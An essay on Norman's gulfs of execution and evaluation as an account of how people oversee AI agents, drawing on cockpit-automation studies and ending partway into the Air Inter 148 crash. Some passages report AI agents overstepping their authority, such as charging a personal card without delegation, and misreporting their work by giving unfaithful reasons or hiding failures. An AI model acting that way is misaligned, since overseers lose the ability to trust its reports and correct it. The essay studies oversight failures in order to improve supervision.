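# Gulfs of execution and evaluation as an account of how people oversee AI agents

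## Norman's two gulfs and what it means to oversee an agent

The gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation are terms from the study of human–computer interaction. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person intends and the actions a system lets them take to bring it about. Someone faces this gulf when they cannot find the command that deletes a page. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between a system's state and what the person can perceive, interpret and judge of it, as when someone has pressed a key and cannot tell whether the page is gone. Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, introduced the pair in the mid-1980s with text editors, spreadsheets and the first office computers with icons in mind.

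AI agents can now work towards a goal by themselves, writing code, browsing the web or editing files through many steps that nobody ordered individually. People have to supervise them and sometimes miss their mistakes. It is an open question whether Norman's account, which was built for text editors, predicts where that supervision goes wrong.

### Where the gulfs come from

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined "direct manipulation" for systems in which users act on visible objects, for instance by moving an icon, and see the effect at once. Users liked such systems, but nobody had explained why they felt direct. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) argues that they feel direct because they take less mental effort to use. A user has to translate a goal into something the machine accepts, and then translate what the machine displays back into the terms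 of the goal. The less translating a system requires, the more direct it feels. The two gulfs are the distances that these translations have to cover.

Their example for the gulf of evaluation is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, and the display has a meter for the current level. The operator has to watch the meter, remember earlier readings and work out the rate in their head. A second display that graphs the rate removes this work. The gulf can therefore be wide even when a display provides all the information the operator needs.

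The same paper separates two ways of building an interface. In a "model world", the objects of interest are on the screen and the user handles them. In a "conversation", the user describes what they want and the system describes what it did, so the interface is an intermediary between the user and a world they do not see. Hutchins and colleagues found the model world more direct, but granted that scripts are better for repetitive jobs and that descriptions can do things that pictures cannot. Johnson and Roberts, in *Direct manipulation*, a short commentary on the Xerox Star office computer, added that direct manipulation encourages people to think of software as a tool, while natural-language interfaces encourage them to think of it as an assistant or agent. A program that carries out written requests is a conversation in the 1985 sense, so its user again works through an intermediary.

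### The seven stages of action

Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, credited the image of a gulf to Hollan and Hutchins and divided the crossing into stages. He began from a mismatch between people's goals, which are psychological, and a machine's controls, which are physical. A bather, for example, wants water at a certain temperature and flow, but the two taps control the amounts of hot and cold water. Translating between the two sets of terms takes seven stages. The first is forming the goal, the next three cross the gulf of execution, and the last three cross the gulf of evaluation.

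Norman's later book *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) has an example of someone reading in an armchair as dusk falls. Carried through every stage, it goes like this:

1. Form a goal: get more light.
2. Form an intention (execution): turn on the lamp, as opposed to opening the curtains or moving the chair.
3. Specify an action (execution): reach over with the left hand and press the switch.
4. Carry it out (execution): press.
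5. Perceive the result (evaluation): the bulb glows.
6. Interpret it (evaluation): the lamp is on and works.
7. Compare it with the goal (evaluation): the page is bright enough to read.

If the bulb stays dark, the reader can easily perceive that. Interpreting it is harder, because a dead bulb, a loose plug and a power cut all look the same from the armchair.

Norman offered the seven stages as a useful approximation and did not believe that the mind cleanly separates them. Two earlier versions of the theory had four stages. People skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. They can also start from an event instead of a goal, as they do in most supervision. Someone monitoring a complex operation has no new goal until an indicator drifts or an alarm sounds. They then diagnose the trouble, and the diagnosis gives them a goal. When they evaluate the result, they must also check whether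 the diagnosis was right.

Norman's example already includes delegation, since the reader in the armchair could also ask somebody else to turn on the lamp. Delegating causes no difficulty here because the reader can see from across the room whether the lamp is on.

### What a system shows of itself

To interpret a system's result, a user needs some idea of how the system works. Norman distinguished the *design model*, which is the designer's conception of the system, from the *user's model*, commonly called a mental model, which is the picture the user builds up of how the system behaves and what it will do next. The *system image* lies between them and consists of everything the system presents to the user, including its controls, displays, error messages and manuals. Designers want users to share their model, but they are not there to explain it, so on Norman's account users learn about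 the system only through its system image.

Norman's refrigerator gave its users a poor conceptual model. It had two controls, labeled "freezer" and "fresh food", so anyone would conclude that each set the temperature of its own compartment. But the machine had a single cooling unit. One control adjusted the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. The instructions told the owner to wait 24 hours after any change, by which time it was hard to remember what the change had been. A good mental model is not enough if the feedback is bad. *The Design of Everyday Things* reports that Norman was convinced he had worked out the correct model but still could not set the temperatures accurately, because nothing showed which control did which job.

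### Asking an agent to book a flight

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes many steps towards it, using tools such as a web browser or code editor, without needing an instruction for each step. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish these systems, which act to pursue goals, from earlier ones, which answered questions or prepared information.

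A traveller has a meeting in Lisbon on Friday morning, and her goal is to be there and alert. She forms the intention of leaving the booking to an agent, specifies the action by writing a request ("a flight to Lisbon on Thursday, under 300 euros") and carries it out by pressing Enter. That completes her side of execution. The agent then searches, compares airlines, decides against a checked bag, fills in the forms and pays. She perceives a message that the flight is booked, perhaps with a list of steps above it. She has to interpret whether the message means that the airline has issued a ticket or is only holding a seat. She also has to compare the outcome with her goal, which includes things her request left out, because a flight that lands at ten to midnight would meet the request but could leave her tired for the meeting.

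If she had booked the flight herself, she would have gone through the seven stages many times, roughly once for each page, and done most of her evaluation along the way. She would have seen the midnight arrival among the results and skipped it. With the agent, she evaluates the choices all at once, after the agent has made them.

In an example from Norman's 1986 chapter, a writer dislikes the look of a printed letter and intends to improve it. The writer then forms narrower intentions, first to replace indented paragraphs with block paragraphs and then to swap one formatting code for another, and finally checks a new printout. Each narrower intention gives the writer something definite to compare the result with. The traveller formed only the broadest intention, and the agent settled the rest. When she looks at the fare conditions, she has no earlier decision of her own to compare them with,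 and must first find out that a decision was made. Norman also warned that delay impairs evaluation, because users forget the details of what they intended. An agent that works for twenty minutes while its user does something else creates this kind of delay.

Execution is also difficult here because the traveller has to know what the agent can do and what to tell it, a problem later writers named the gulf of envisioning. But she has far fewer actions to find than on an airline's website.

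She learns about the agent's work mostly from its *trace*. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, use the word for the information that a system gives about its progress: the plan, descriptions of each action and the reason for it, summaries, references and screenshots. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) lists similar contents for the traces of coding agents: each tool call, its result, and a running commentary in ordinary language. The trace is a large part of the agent's system image, but the agent writes much of it anew for every task, whereas a refrigerator's labels are fixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations from generative AI did not always match the process that produced the answer. Even an accurate trace can, like the meter on the water tank, contain all the information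 but leave the reader to put it together.

Agents can give users ways to intervene. Magentic-UI, the experimental web agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets its user edit the plan before work starts, take over the browser at any point, and approve or refuse consequential actions. Someone buying museum tickets can tell it to prefer the museum's own website and can refuse the payment. These controls belong to execution, but using them to correct a mistake depends on evaluation. If the agent has picked the wrong day, they don't help until the user notices.

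Norman anticipated some of this in the 1986 chapter, warning that an "intelligent" system can turn its user into "a passive observer of operations" and that people feel like bystanders when tools don't show what they are doing. Norman still saw value in clever software, and wished that a favourite pinball-building game could recognise more of what its players were trying to do. Norman proposed that tools make their operations and assumptions visible, and applied the same reasoning to automation in a 1990 paper.

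### Oversight

Oversight means supervising an agent so that someone notices its failures and corrects them. Researchers disagree about how closely the person must watch. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that meaningful oversight requires humans to be able to monitor agents in real time and override them, but concedes that the speed and number of agents make this hard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, with the number of points depending on how risky and how reversible the action is.

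Baum and colleagues take from Thomas Sheridan, a theorist of automation, a list of five jobs that a supervisor does: plan the task, teach the machine, monitor it, intervene, and learn from the outcome. Planning and teaching happen before an agent acts, monitoring and intervening while it acts, and learning afterwards. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she reviewed each reply before it went out, she would lose the time that the agent was supposed to save. They would therefore put most of the effort into setting rules and conditions for escalation beforehand and inspecting the agent's work afterwards, and keep live intervention for the cases that the rules single out.

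That is sensible for managing workload, and it reduces how often someone has to look, but it does not remove the gulf of evaluation. A person who inspects finished work still has to perceive it, interpret it and compare it with what they wanted, and they remember less of the context than someone who watched the work being done.

What a person can see also depends on when and how they oversee the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several positions, including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring a stream of actions and inspecting the result, each of which comes with different information and a different workload. If the traveller approves a plan, she reads "find the cheapest direct flight" but sees no fares. If she confirms the payment, she sees a price but perhaps no refund terms. If the agent asks her only after an irreversible step, she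 has been notified but has no control.

### Modes and surprises

Several further terms come from research on automated machinery, which people supervised long before AI agents existed. A *mode* is a setting that changes how a machine behaves or what effect an input has. A coding agent, for example, may have one mode in which it only proposes changes to files and another in which it makes them. *Mode confusion* is mistaking which mode a machine is in, or expecting it to behave as it would in a different mode. Acting on that mistake produces a *mode error*, which the chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines as an operator doing what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. The chapter attributes the error to the person and the machine together, since it requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently from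 mode to mode.

An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do what the operator expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected the questions that airline pilots ask in such moments, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" The first is almost word for word a question about evaluation in Norman's sense. The pilots also say that there must be some way to get the machine to do what they want, which is a remark about execution.

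Woods and Sarter judged the danger greatest when three conditions occur together: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An AI agent meets the first condition by definition. Whether the other two hold depends on the user and the design.

### Prediction or label

Suppose the traveller ends up with a ticket for the wrong Thursday. An analyst could correctly attribute this to execution, because the traveller's request gave no date, or to evaluation, because she overlooked the date in the confirmation. Norman's seven stages, from forming a goal to judging the outcome, cover almost everything a person does with a machine, so every failure will fit one of them after it has happened, and that fit is weak evidence for the account. The evidence is stronger if someone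 can use the account to predict the stage beforehand, and if other explanations, such as tiredness or too much trust in the machine, would have predicted something different.

In a 1986 chapter, Norman defended approximate theories because designers can use them. His example was a sketch of short-term memory with five slots, in which each item has a half-life of 1.5 seconds. He called the sketch "clearly wrong in all its details" but still valuable. Designers can calculate with the numbers in that sketch, but the account of the two gulfs gives them no numbers to use. Hutchins and colleagues proposed that directness falls as mental effort rises, but admitted that they knew of no way to measure what a designer gains on one side against what is lost on the other. Nobody can therefore use the two gulfs to predict how many errors a supervisor will miss. At most, a designer can use them to identify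 the stage at which supervision will break down and the kind of change to the display or the controls that ought to help.

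## What the two gulfs predict, and what rival explanations predict

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published in 1990), Norman argues that operators lose track of what automatic equipment is doing because it gives them too little feedback. He says the equipment works well in normal conditions, but when it reaches its limits, operators have to take over without knowing what led up to the failure. Critics of automation in the 1980s often blamed accidents on "overautomation" instead, meaning that machines had taken over so much of the work that operators lost track of it.

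Norman's first case is a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The loss would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot kept correcting for it until it could do no more. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

In another case, which a captain reported to NASA in 1987, the flight engineer was feeding all three engines from one fuel tank and saw the level in a different tank fall. He didn't know what this meant, but he mentioned it. The captain sent him to look at the wing, and then noticed the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the autopilot had been holding the aircraft level without the crew noticing.

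One of Norman's cases involves no automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps from a heart attack. The first officer remarked that they were too low and got no reply, which was normal because this captain hardly ever replied. United Airlines had earlier asked captains to feign incapacity in a simulator, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft crashed. Norman concluded that silence is dangerous whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. In a thought experiment he had not yet tested, he imagined the 747's captain handing control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more.

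The cases do not fit the argument neatly, because both autopilots made their corrections by turning the pilots' own control wheels, where the crews could see them. Norman admitted this, and added that when the fuel leak was informally re-run in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer again missed the wheel, even though he had read the accident report. He argued that feedback has to draw attention to a developing problem. More alarms would not do that, because crews already had too many unreliable ones. Norman wanted feedback more like the conversation of a good crew, but conceded that nobody knew how to build it. Designers also had little reason to try, since a device can do its own job without giving feedback.

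An AI agent's running commentary resembles a crew's talk, and so allows a test of Norman's proposal that was not possible in 1989.

### More gulfs for AI

People seldom have trouble deciding to click "Bold" in a word processor, so most research on interfaces took the second of Norman's stages, forming an intention, for granted. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argued that this stage becomes the hard part when people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents. Users no longer have to find the right commands, which narrows the gulf of execution, but they have to work out what to ask for. The *gulf of envisioning* is the distance between what someone first has in mind and a request that anticipates what the model can do with it.

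Subramonyam and colleagues divided this gulf into three gaps. The user may not know how to turn a goal into a task that the model can carry out (the capability gap), how to word the request (the instruction gap), or what to expect from the output (the intentionality gap). Their example is a request for a retirement toast. A user who hasn't considered how long or how funny the toast should be has nothing to compare the draft with, and may accept it as it is. Designers can narrow the gulf of evaluation by improving the display, but the user still has to decide what they want.

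They illustrated this theoretical argument with three existing interfaces but did not test it in an experiment. Researchers still use the idea. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats the gulf of envisioning as a core design problem and connects it with users' habit of leaving necessary detail out of their requests.

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, started from a different change. Users of older software choose operations, whereas users of AI describe an outcome and leave the operations to the system. They replaced Norman's two gulfs with three:

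- The specification gulf concerns agreeing with the system on what it should produce.
- The process gulf concerns seeing and controlling how it does so.
- The validation gulf, which corresponds to what they call evaluation alignment, concerns checking and understanding the output.

The main addition to Norman's account is the process gulf. An agent can make many choices between request and result, whereas nothing worth supervising happens between pressing a delete key and losing a word. Terry and colleagues described this gulf as spanning both of Norman's, since people may need to control the process and may also want to audit it to understand the result. They also distinguished verifying a result from understanding it. For example, someone can run a to-do app and find that it works without understanding any of its code. Norman thought good design could bridge the original gulfs, but Terry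 and colleagues warned that for sufficiently advanced AI it may be impossible to bridge any of the three completely.

The position paper *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) kept these three concerns and added two that develop over time. *Adaptation* is what an agent should carry over from earlier jobs, and *recalibration* is how people change their trust and habits as they learn what it can do. For instance, after several good bookings, a traveller may start to read only the summary. Norman's stages describe a single pass from goal to judgement, so they leave out how earlier passes affect the person judging.

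Long and Chilton also raised the question of what an agent has the authority to decide. In one of their examples, an agent finds that the company's payment account has expired, charges the flight to the user's personal card and reports only that the booking is done. The user has the right flight but does not know that the agent made a decision she never delegated.

Each addition describes something real, but Norman's stages could already be made to fit almost any failure after it happened, and extra gulfs make the account still harder to refute. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), for example, sorts the difficulties its participants reported under three gulfs after the fact. Norman's cockpit cases have the same weakness. The fuel gauge counts as useful feedback because the flight engineer noticed it, and the control wheel counts as poor feedback because the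 crew overlooked it. To fix this, researchers would have to decide beforehand what the terms mean and which results would show the account to be wrong.

### Five predictions

The predictions below follow from the two gulfs and, in the last case, from the gulf of envisioning. Norman did not state them in this form, and the second prediction goes further than anything he claimed.

1. People miss errors without a visible signal far more often than errors with one. A signal is something that marks the work as wrong, such as an alarm or a failed test. An error in an agent's work that no signal reveals is a *silent defect*. The position of the control wheel was not a signal in this sense, because a pilot had to work out that it meant trouble. The prediction fails if people catch silent defects about as often as signalled errors of similar difficulty.

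2. Each missed error belongs to one stage of action. A supervisor may never have looked at the wrong figure (perceiving), may have looked and misread it (interpreting), or may have understood it without noticing that it conflicted with the goal (comparing). The distinction matters to a designer, since a larger warning does nothing for someone who misunderstands it. The prediction fails if independent judges with the same recordings cannot agree on the stage, or if most misses involve several stages at once. The Cape Cod crash is awkward here. The first officer saw that the approach was low, misread the captain's silence, and then did not take the controls.

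3. Showing the agent's work better raises detection. "Better" means that the supervisor has less interpreting and comparing to do, and someone has to decide which display meets that standard before the test begins. Otherwise a defender of the gulfs can dismiss any display that fails as not good enough. The prediction fails if people with the better display catch no more of the same errors.

4. People who cannot foresee the effect of a correction hold back from making it. Subramonyam and colleagues described how people rehearse an action mentally before they choose it, as when a writer imagines a long heading on the page and shortens it. That rehearsal is difficult if one remark to an agent might lead it to rewrite six files. The prediction fails if people correct an agent as readily when they can't tell what will follow as when they can. A test also has to exclude other motives. The first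 officer at Cape Cod knew what taking the controls would do, but the captain was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer.

5. A vague goal defeats evaluation even when the display shows everything. This applies to errors that depend on what the user wants, such as a flight that lands too late, since anyone can see that a program has crashed. An experimenter could give two groups the same complete record, ask only one of them to settle the details of their goal first, and later point out every doubtful choice to both. The prediction fails if the group with the vague goal had already noticed as many of the choices it objects to.

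The first prediction is the least informative, because almost any theory of attention would make it too. Defenders of the account can also use the third and fifth predictions to explain away each other's failures. If a better display does not help, for example, they can say that the users' goals were vague. A fair test of the third prediction therefore has to give people a definite goal.

### Four rivals

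Bainbridge (1983) anticipated most of the rival explanations in *Ironies of Automation*, pointing out that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, and then ask that same operator to check the machine. Some of the paper supports Norman, such as Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it is beyond control, as happened with the 747. But Bainbridge also described operators who would fail even with a good display.

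One reason is complacency. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something for more than about half an hour if very little happens, and operators will not watch a display if the system almost never fails. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the idea on 40 people in a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected its failures substantially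 less often than the others did. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

That is good evidence that detection can change for reasons other than a change in feedback. It is weaker evidence that success breeds complacency, because the study compared constant with varying reliability, and the constant group included people whose routine was often wrong. It also suggests that complacency affects people who have other things to do, as most users of AI agents do. Norman came close to accepting this rival explanation in a later essay on automated cars, which restated the 1990 argument as a warning that human supervisors would "learn complacency". That may well be true, but complacency is a different explanation from poor feedback and needs a different test.

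A second rival explanation is that people choose whether to check an AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. When checking isn't worth it, they *overrely*, meaning that they accept the AI's wrong answers. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, they overrelied just as much with an explanation of the AI's answer as without one. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance because checking one took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance fell further when the explanations were easier to follow, and also when correct answers paid more.

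The result with easier explanations fits the two gulfs equally well, but the effect of payment does not, because paying people doesn't change what is on the screen. These effects may not be the same size when people oversee agents, because a maze has a single correct exit, while an agent's long piece of work may have no single answer to check against.

On the third explanation, detection depends on how well the supervisor knows the subject. Bainbridge argued that a monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like, and that this knowledge develops through use and fades without it. The first supervisors of an automated plant were former manual operators who still had their old skills, but later generations would not have them. This explanation concerns knowledge of the subject, whereas Norman's mental models concern knowledge of the agent. A traveller may understand exactly how her booking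 agent works and still not know that a 40-minute connection is too short. Terry and colleagues blur this distinction because their validation gulf includes output that exceeds the user's expertise.

The last rival explanation is that an agent writes the account of its own work, and that account can be wrong. Norman's autopilot could not misreport its corrections, because it made them by moving the wheel. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, and gave reports that concealed failures. Presenting a false report more clearly may only make it more convincing. The supervisor instead needs another source, such as the raw log or the file itself. One could still call this a very wide gulf of evaluation, though a clearer display would not be the remedy.

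Mitchell and colleagues combine several of these rival explanations into a broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an agent's requests all day stop reading them, and people who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it. Expertise only partly protects against this, since experienced developers also rely too much on agents when working in an unfamiliar programming language. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, hasty approvals could reward work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

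Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools and more transparency are necessary but not enough to solve the problem. They say explanations require the attention and judgement that long use of agents wears down, and no display relieves the fatigue of a long session. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and some of the evidence for lasting loss of skill is early or comes from users' own reports. If they are right, a better display could raise detection in an hour-long experiment but do much less for someone who has supervised agents for a year.

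The table sets out where the forecasts differ. "Detection" is the share of an agent's errors that a supervisor catches.

| What changes, with everything else held fixed | Forecast from the two gulfs | Forecast from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds many times in a row | No change | Complacency: detection falls |
| The supervisor earns more for each error caught | No change | Cost and benefit: detection rises |
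| The supervisor knows the subject better | Little change | Expertise: detection rises |
| A designer makes the agent's report clearer, but the report is false | Detection rises | Unreliable reports: no change, or detection falls |
| An independent record replaces the agent's report and is no easier to read | No change | Unreliable reports: detection rises |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and many experiments change more than one thing. For example, a redesigned trace is often both clearer and shorter, so a rise in detection would fit Norman's explanation and that of Vasconcelos and colleagues equally well. These two explanations are the hardest to tell apart because Hutchins, Hollan and Norman defined directness in terms of mental effort. To separate them, an experimenter has to keep the display the same and change what the supervisor stands to gain or lose.

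## Pilots surprised by cockpit automation

The flight management system is a computer that can fly an airliner from takeoff to landing using instructions the pilots typed in beforehand. Pilots can also give it short-term orders, such as a new heading or altitude, with knobs and buttons on a separate panel. The system carries out each order in one of many modes, and small letter codes on the pilots' main display show which mode is active.

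Nadine Sarter and David Woods, researchers at Ohio State University, spent much of the 1990s studying problems in how pilots work with this system. Cockpits are a good place to look for Norman's gulfs because some rival explanations hardly apply there. Pilots know how to fly, so ignorance of the subject is an unlikely cause, and the system normally shows its own modes correctly. But pilots have definite goals, such as levelling off at 5,000 feet, so cockpit studies cannot test prediction 5 (a vague goal defeats evaluation).

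### What pilots reported

Sarter and Woods (1993) brought several of their studies together in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. The earliest was a survey published in 1992. They approached 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they didn't understand. The figure was 54% among pilots who had never flown another computerised cockpit and 11% among those who had.

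The survey also asked for specific incidents. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where it should have started descending, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The crew eventually worked out why and started the descent themselves. The system then put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

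Pilots also sent in 54 reports about typing data into the computer, most often because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats. The computer rejected the entry with the message "Invalid Entry" and gave no help in finding the right format. This is the gulf of execution, and some of these struggles contributed to aircraft breaking altitude limits. But the pilots at least knew that their instruction had failed. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had ordered, and the first clue was often a change in the aircraft's rate of climb or descent.

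Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply. A survey like this also misses every mode change that a pilot never noticed.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods published an experiment in 1994 that was designed to find problems pilots might not know they had. Twenty airline pilots each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator, with an instructor in the other seat. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were just finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built the flight around situations that had caused trouble in the survey, and asked the pilots questions during quiet stretches.

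Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine jobs, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse on questions about what the system would do in less usual situations:

| Question or task | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict the two main mode indications during the takeoff run | 5 |
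| Say at what altitude the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Say how the system holds its speed in one type of automatic descent | 9 |
| Say the same for the other type | 8 |

The takeoff question shows how a gap in a pilot's mental model can lead to error. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle keeps pushing the engines towards takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the throttle levers back without disconnecting it, the levers move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection, and three of them realised their mistake when the experimenters asked about it directly. Of the four who answered correctly, one was following standard procedure without knowing the reason for it.

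Seven pilots knew no way to leave the approach mode. The paper gives two different counts of those who suggested a method that would not work, seven in its results section and fourteen in its discussion. Pilots need to know a working method because a controller may order a sudden turn during an approach to avoid a collision, which would leave no time for failed attempts.

These failures happened because the pilots lacked knowledge of the automation, which is what Norman meant by a poor mental model. One pilot remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The failures are hard to blame on complacency or on a decision that checking wasn't worth the effort, since the experimenters asked the pilots directly and many still did not know the answer. The pilots weren't ignorant of flying either, as the experienced group averaged more than 8,000 flight hours.

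Most of the counts, though, measure what pilots could explain, and a pilot who cannot explain the throttle might still notice the levers moving. One part of the experiment was a better test of noticing. During the final descent, the experimenters cut off the simulated glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the glideslope indicator and guidance bars vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise this, although they were looking straight at it. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to announce a fault. The result fits prediction 1 (people miss errors that have no visible signal), but the experimenters did not time the pilots or give a comparison group an alarm.

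Pilots also had trouble with execution. On eleven occasions, a pilot entered a new target but did not engage the mode that would have acted on it. Five of the six newcomers did this at least once, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. The button for the mode was on a different panel from the keyboard, which may have contributed. Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would understand that being given a new altitude means flying to it.

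### Mode changes that nobody ordered

A simple device changes mode when the user changes it, but a flight management system can also change mode without an immediate command. Woods and Sarter call this an *indirect mode change*. It can happen when the aircraft reaches a target, when it is about to leave its safe speed range, or when an input has a side effect in that situation.

Suppose a 737-300 pilot orders a climb at a fixed vertical speed that is too high for the aircraft to maintain its airspeed. The system drops the ordered rate and switches to a mode that protects the airspeed, so the rate of climb changes without any action by the crew. When Sarter and Woods asked the pilots in the simulator what would happen, all six newcomers and five of the fourteen experienced pilots got it wrong.

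A side effect of a pilot's input contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Within that range, the input also started an "open descent", a mode change it would not normally cause. In this mode the engines idle, the aircraft descends steeply to maintain its speed, and any altitude limits in the programmed route do not apply. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling. Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within 200 feet of the earlier altitude, and so neither expected a mode change nor looked for one.

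Woods and Sarter blamed surprises on three conditions: unprompted action by the automation, gaps in the pilot's mental model, and weak feedback. Norman's account covers all three, but some better than others.

A system that acts unprompted widens the gulf of evaluation. Someone who has just pressed a key knows to check the result, but an indirect mode change doesn't follow an action that would prompt the pilot to check. The only notice is a new letter code, and one pilot told Woods and Sarter that changes can creep in unless you stare at the display. This condition therefore bears on prediction 1.

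Gaps in a pilot's mental model affect both gulfs. A pilot who doesn't know how a mode works may misread its code, which is a failure of evaluation. The pilot may also be unable to tell what an input will do, which is a failure of execution. Prediction 4 follows from this: people hold back from corrections whose effects they cannot foresee. The simulator study offers only mixed support for it. Near the ground, experienced pilots mostly avoided the computer and used the panel, whose modes hold whatever target the pilot sets. But they also gave time as a reason, since typing means looking down. When they had to descend unexpectedly from 29,000 feet, 79% of them chose the computer, explaining that they had enough time to program it. Some of their reasoning did concern foresight. They said that switching between the two systems made it harder to keep track of modes and targets.

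Weak feedback widens the gulf of evaluation and bears on prediction 3, that a better display raises detection. Woods and Sarter distinguished the availability of data from its *observability*, which depends on how much mental work it takes to interpret. The water-tank meter that Hutchins, Hollan and Norman described also gives data that takes work to interpret. Pilots had a moving map that showed at a glance where the aircraft was going when it steered left or right, but they had numbers and codes for climbing and descending. Woods and Sarter wanted displays that would highlight mode changes and show what the system was going to do next. They had not yet tested such a display, so their work gives a reason to believe prediction 3 but does not confirm it.

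Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered a mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off. In terms of Norman's stages, the crew failed to interpret the mode and only noticed the problem later, when they compared the aircraft's path with their goal. By then they might have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter reported this pattern across their own studies, incident reports and accidents, but gave no count of how many surprises crews discovered in each way.

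They also argued that better displays would not be enough. If pilots can see that the machine is wrong but can only switch it off, they lose its help when they are busiest. Pilots were often reluctant to switch off a misbehaving system, and when asked why they hadn't, they said they had been trying to get it to do what they had programmed. These pilots already knew that something was wrong, so their failure was one of execution.

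Short training, as well as poor displays, may explain the gaps in pilots' knowledge. Airlines were under pressure to shorten training, and many taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the others in service. In Norman's account, users learn a system through what it shows them, so a better display should also produce better mental models. If short training is to blame, more practice would help without any change to the display. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, treats poor mental models and poor information about the automation's state as separate causes that need different remedies. They are hard to separate in practice because, as Sarter and Woods pointed out, pilots who get little feedback also have little chance to correct a wrong idea of how the system works. This is awkward for prediction 2 (each missed error belongs to one stage), because the same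 missed mode change could be a failure to perceive the code or a failure to understand it.

In their full flight simulator study, *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) still treated the lack of "mode awareness" as a major problem on modern flight decks. They denied that it was simply a problem with pilots.

### Air Inter 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The autopilot had been descending at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate.

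The A320's autopilot could descend in either of two modes. In one, the pilot selected a vertical speed in feet per minute, and in the other, the angle of the flight path in degrees. Both modes used the same knob and small window, and a button switched between them. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, a descent at 3.3 degrees appeared in the window as "-3.3" and a descent at 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". Letters nearby showed which mode was active. The captain had mentioned the angle of 3.3 degrees while preparing for the approach.

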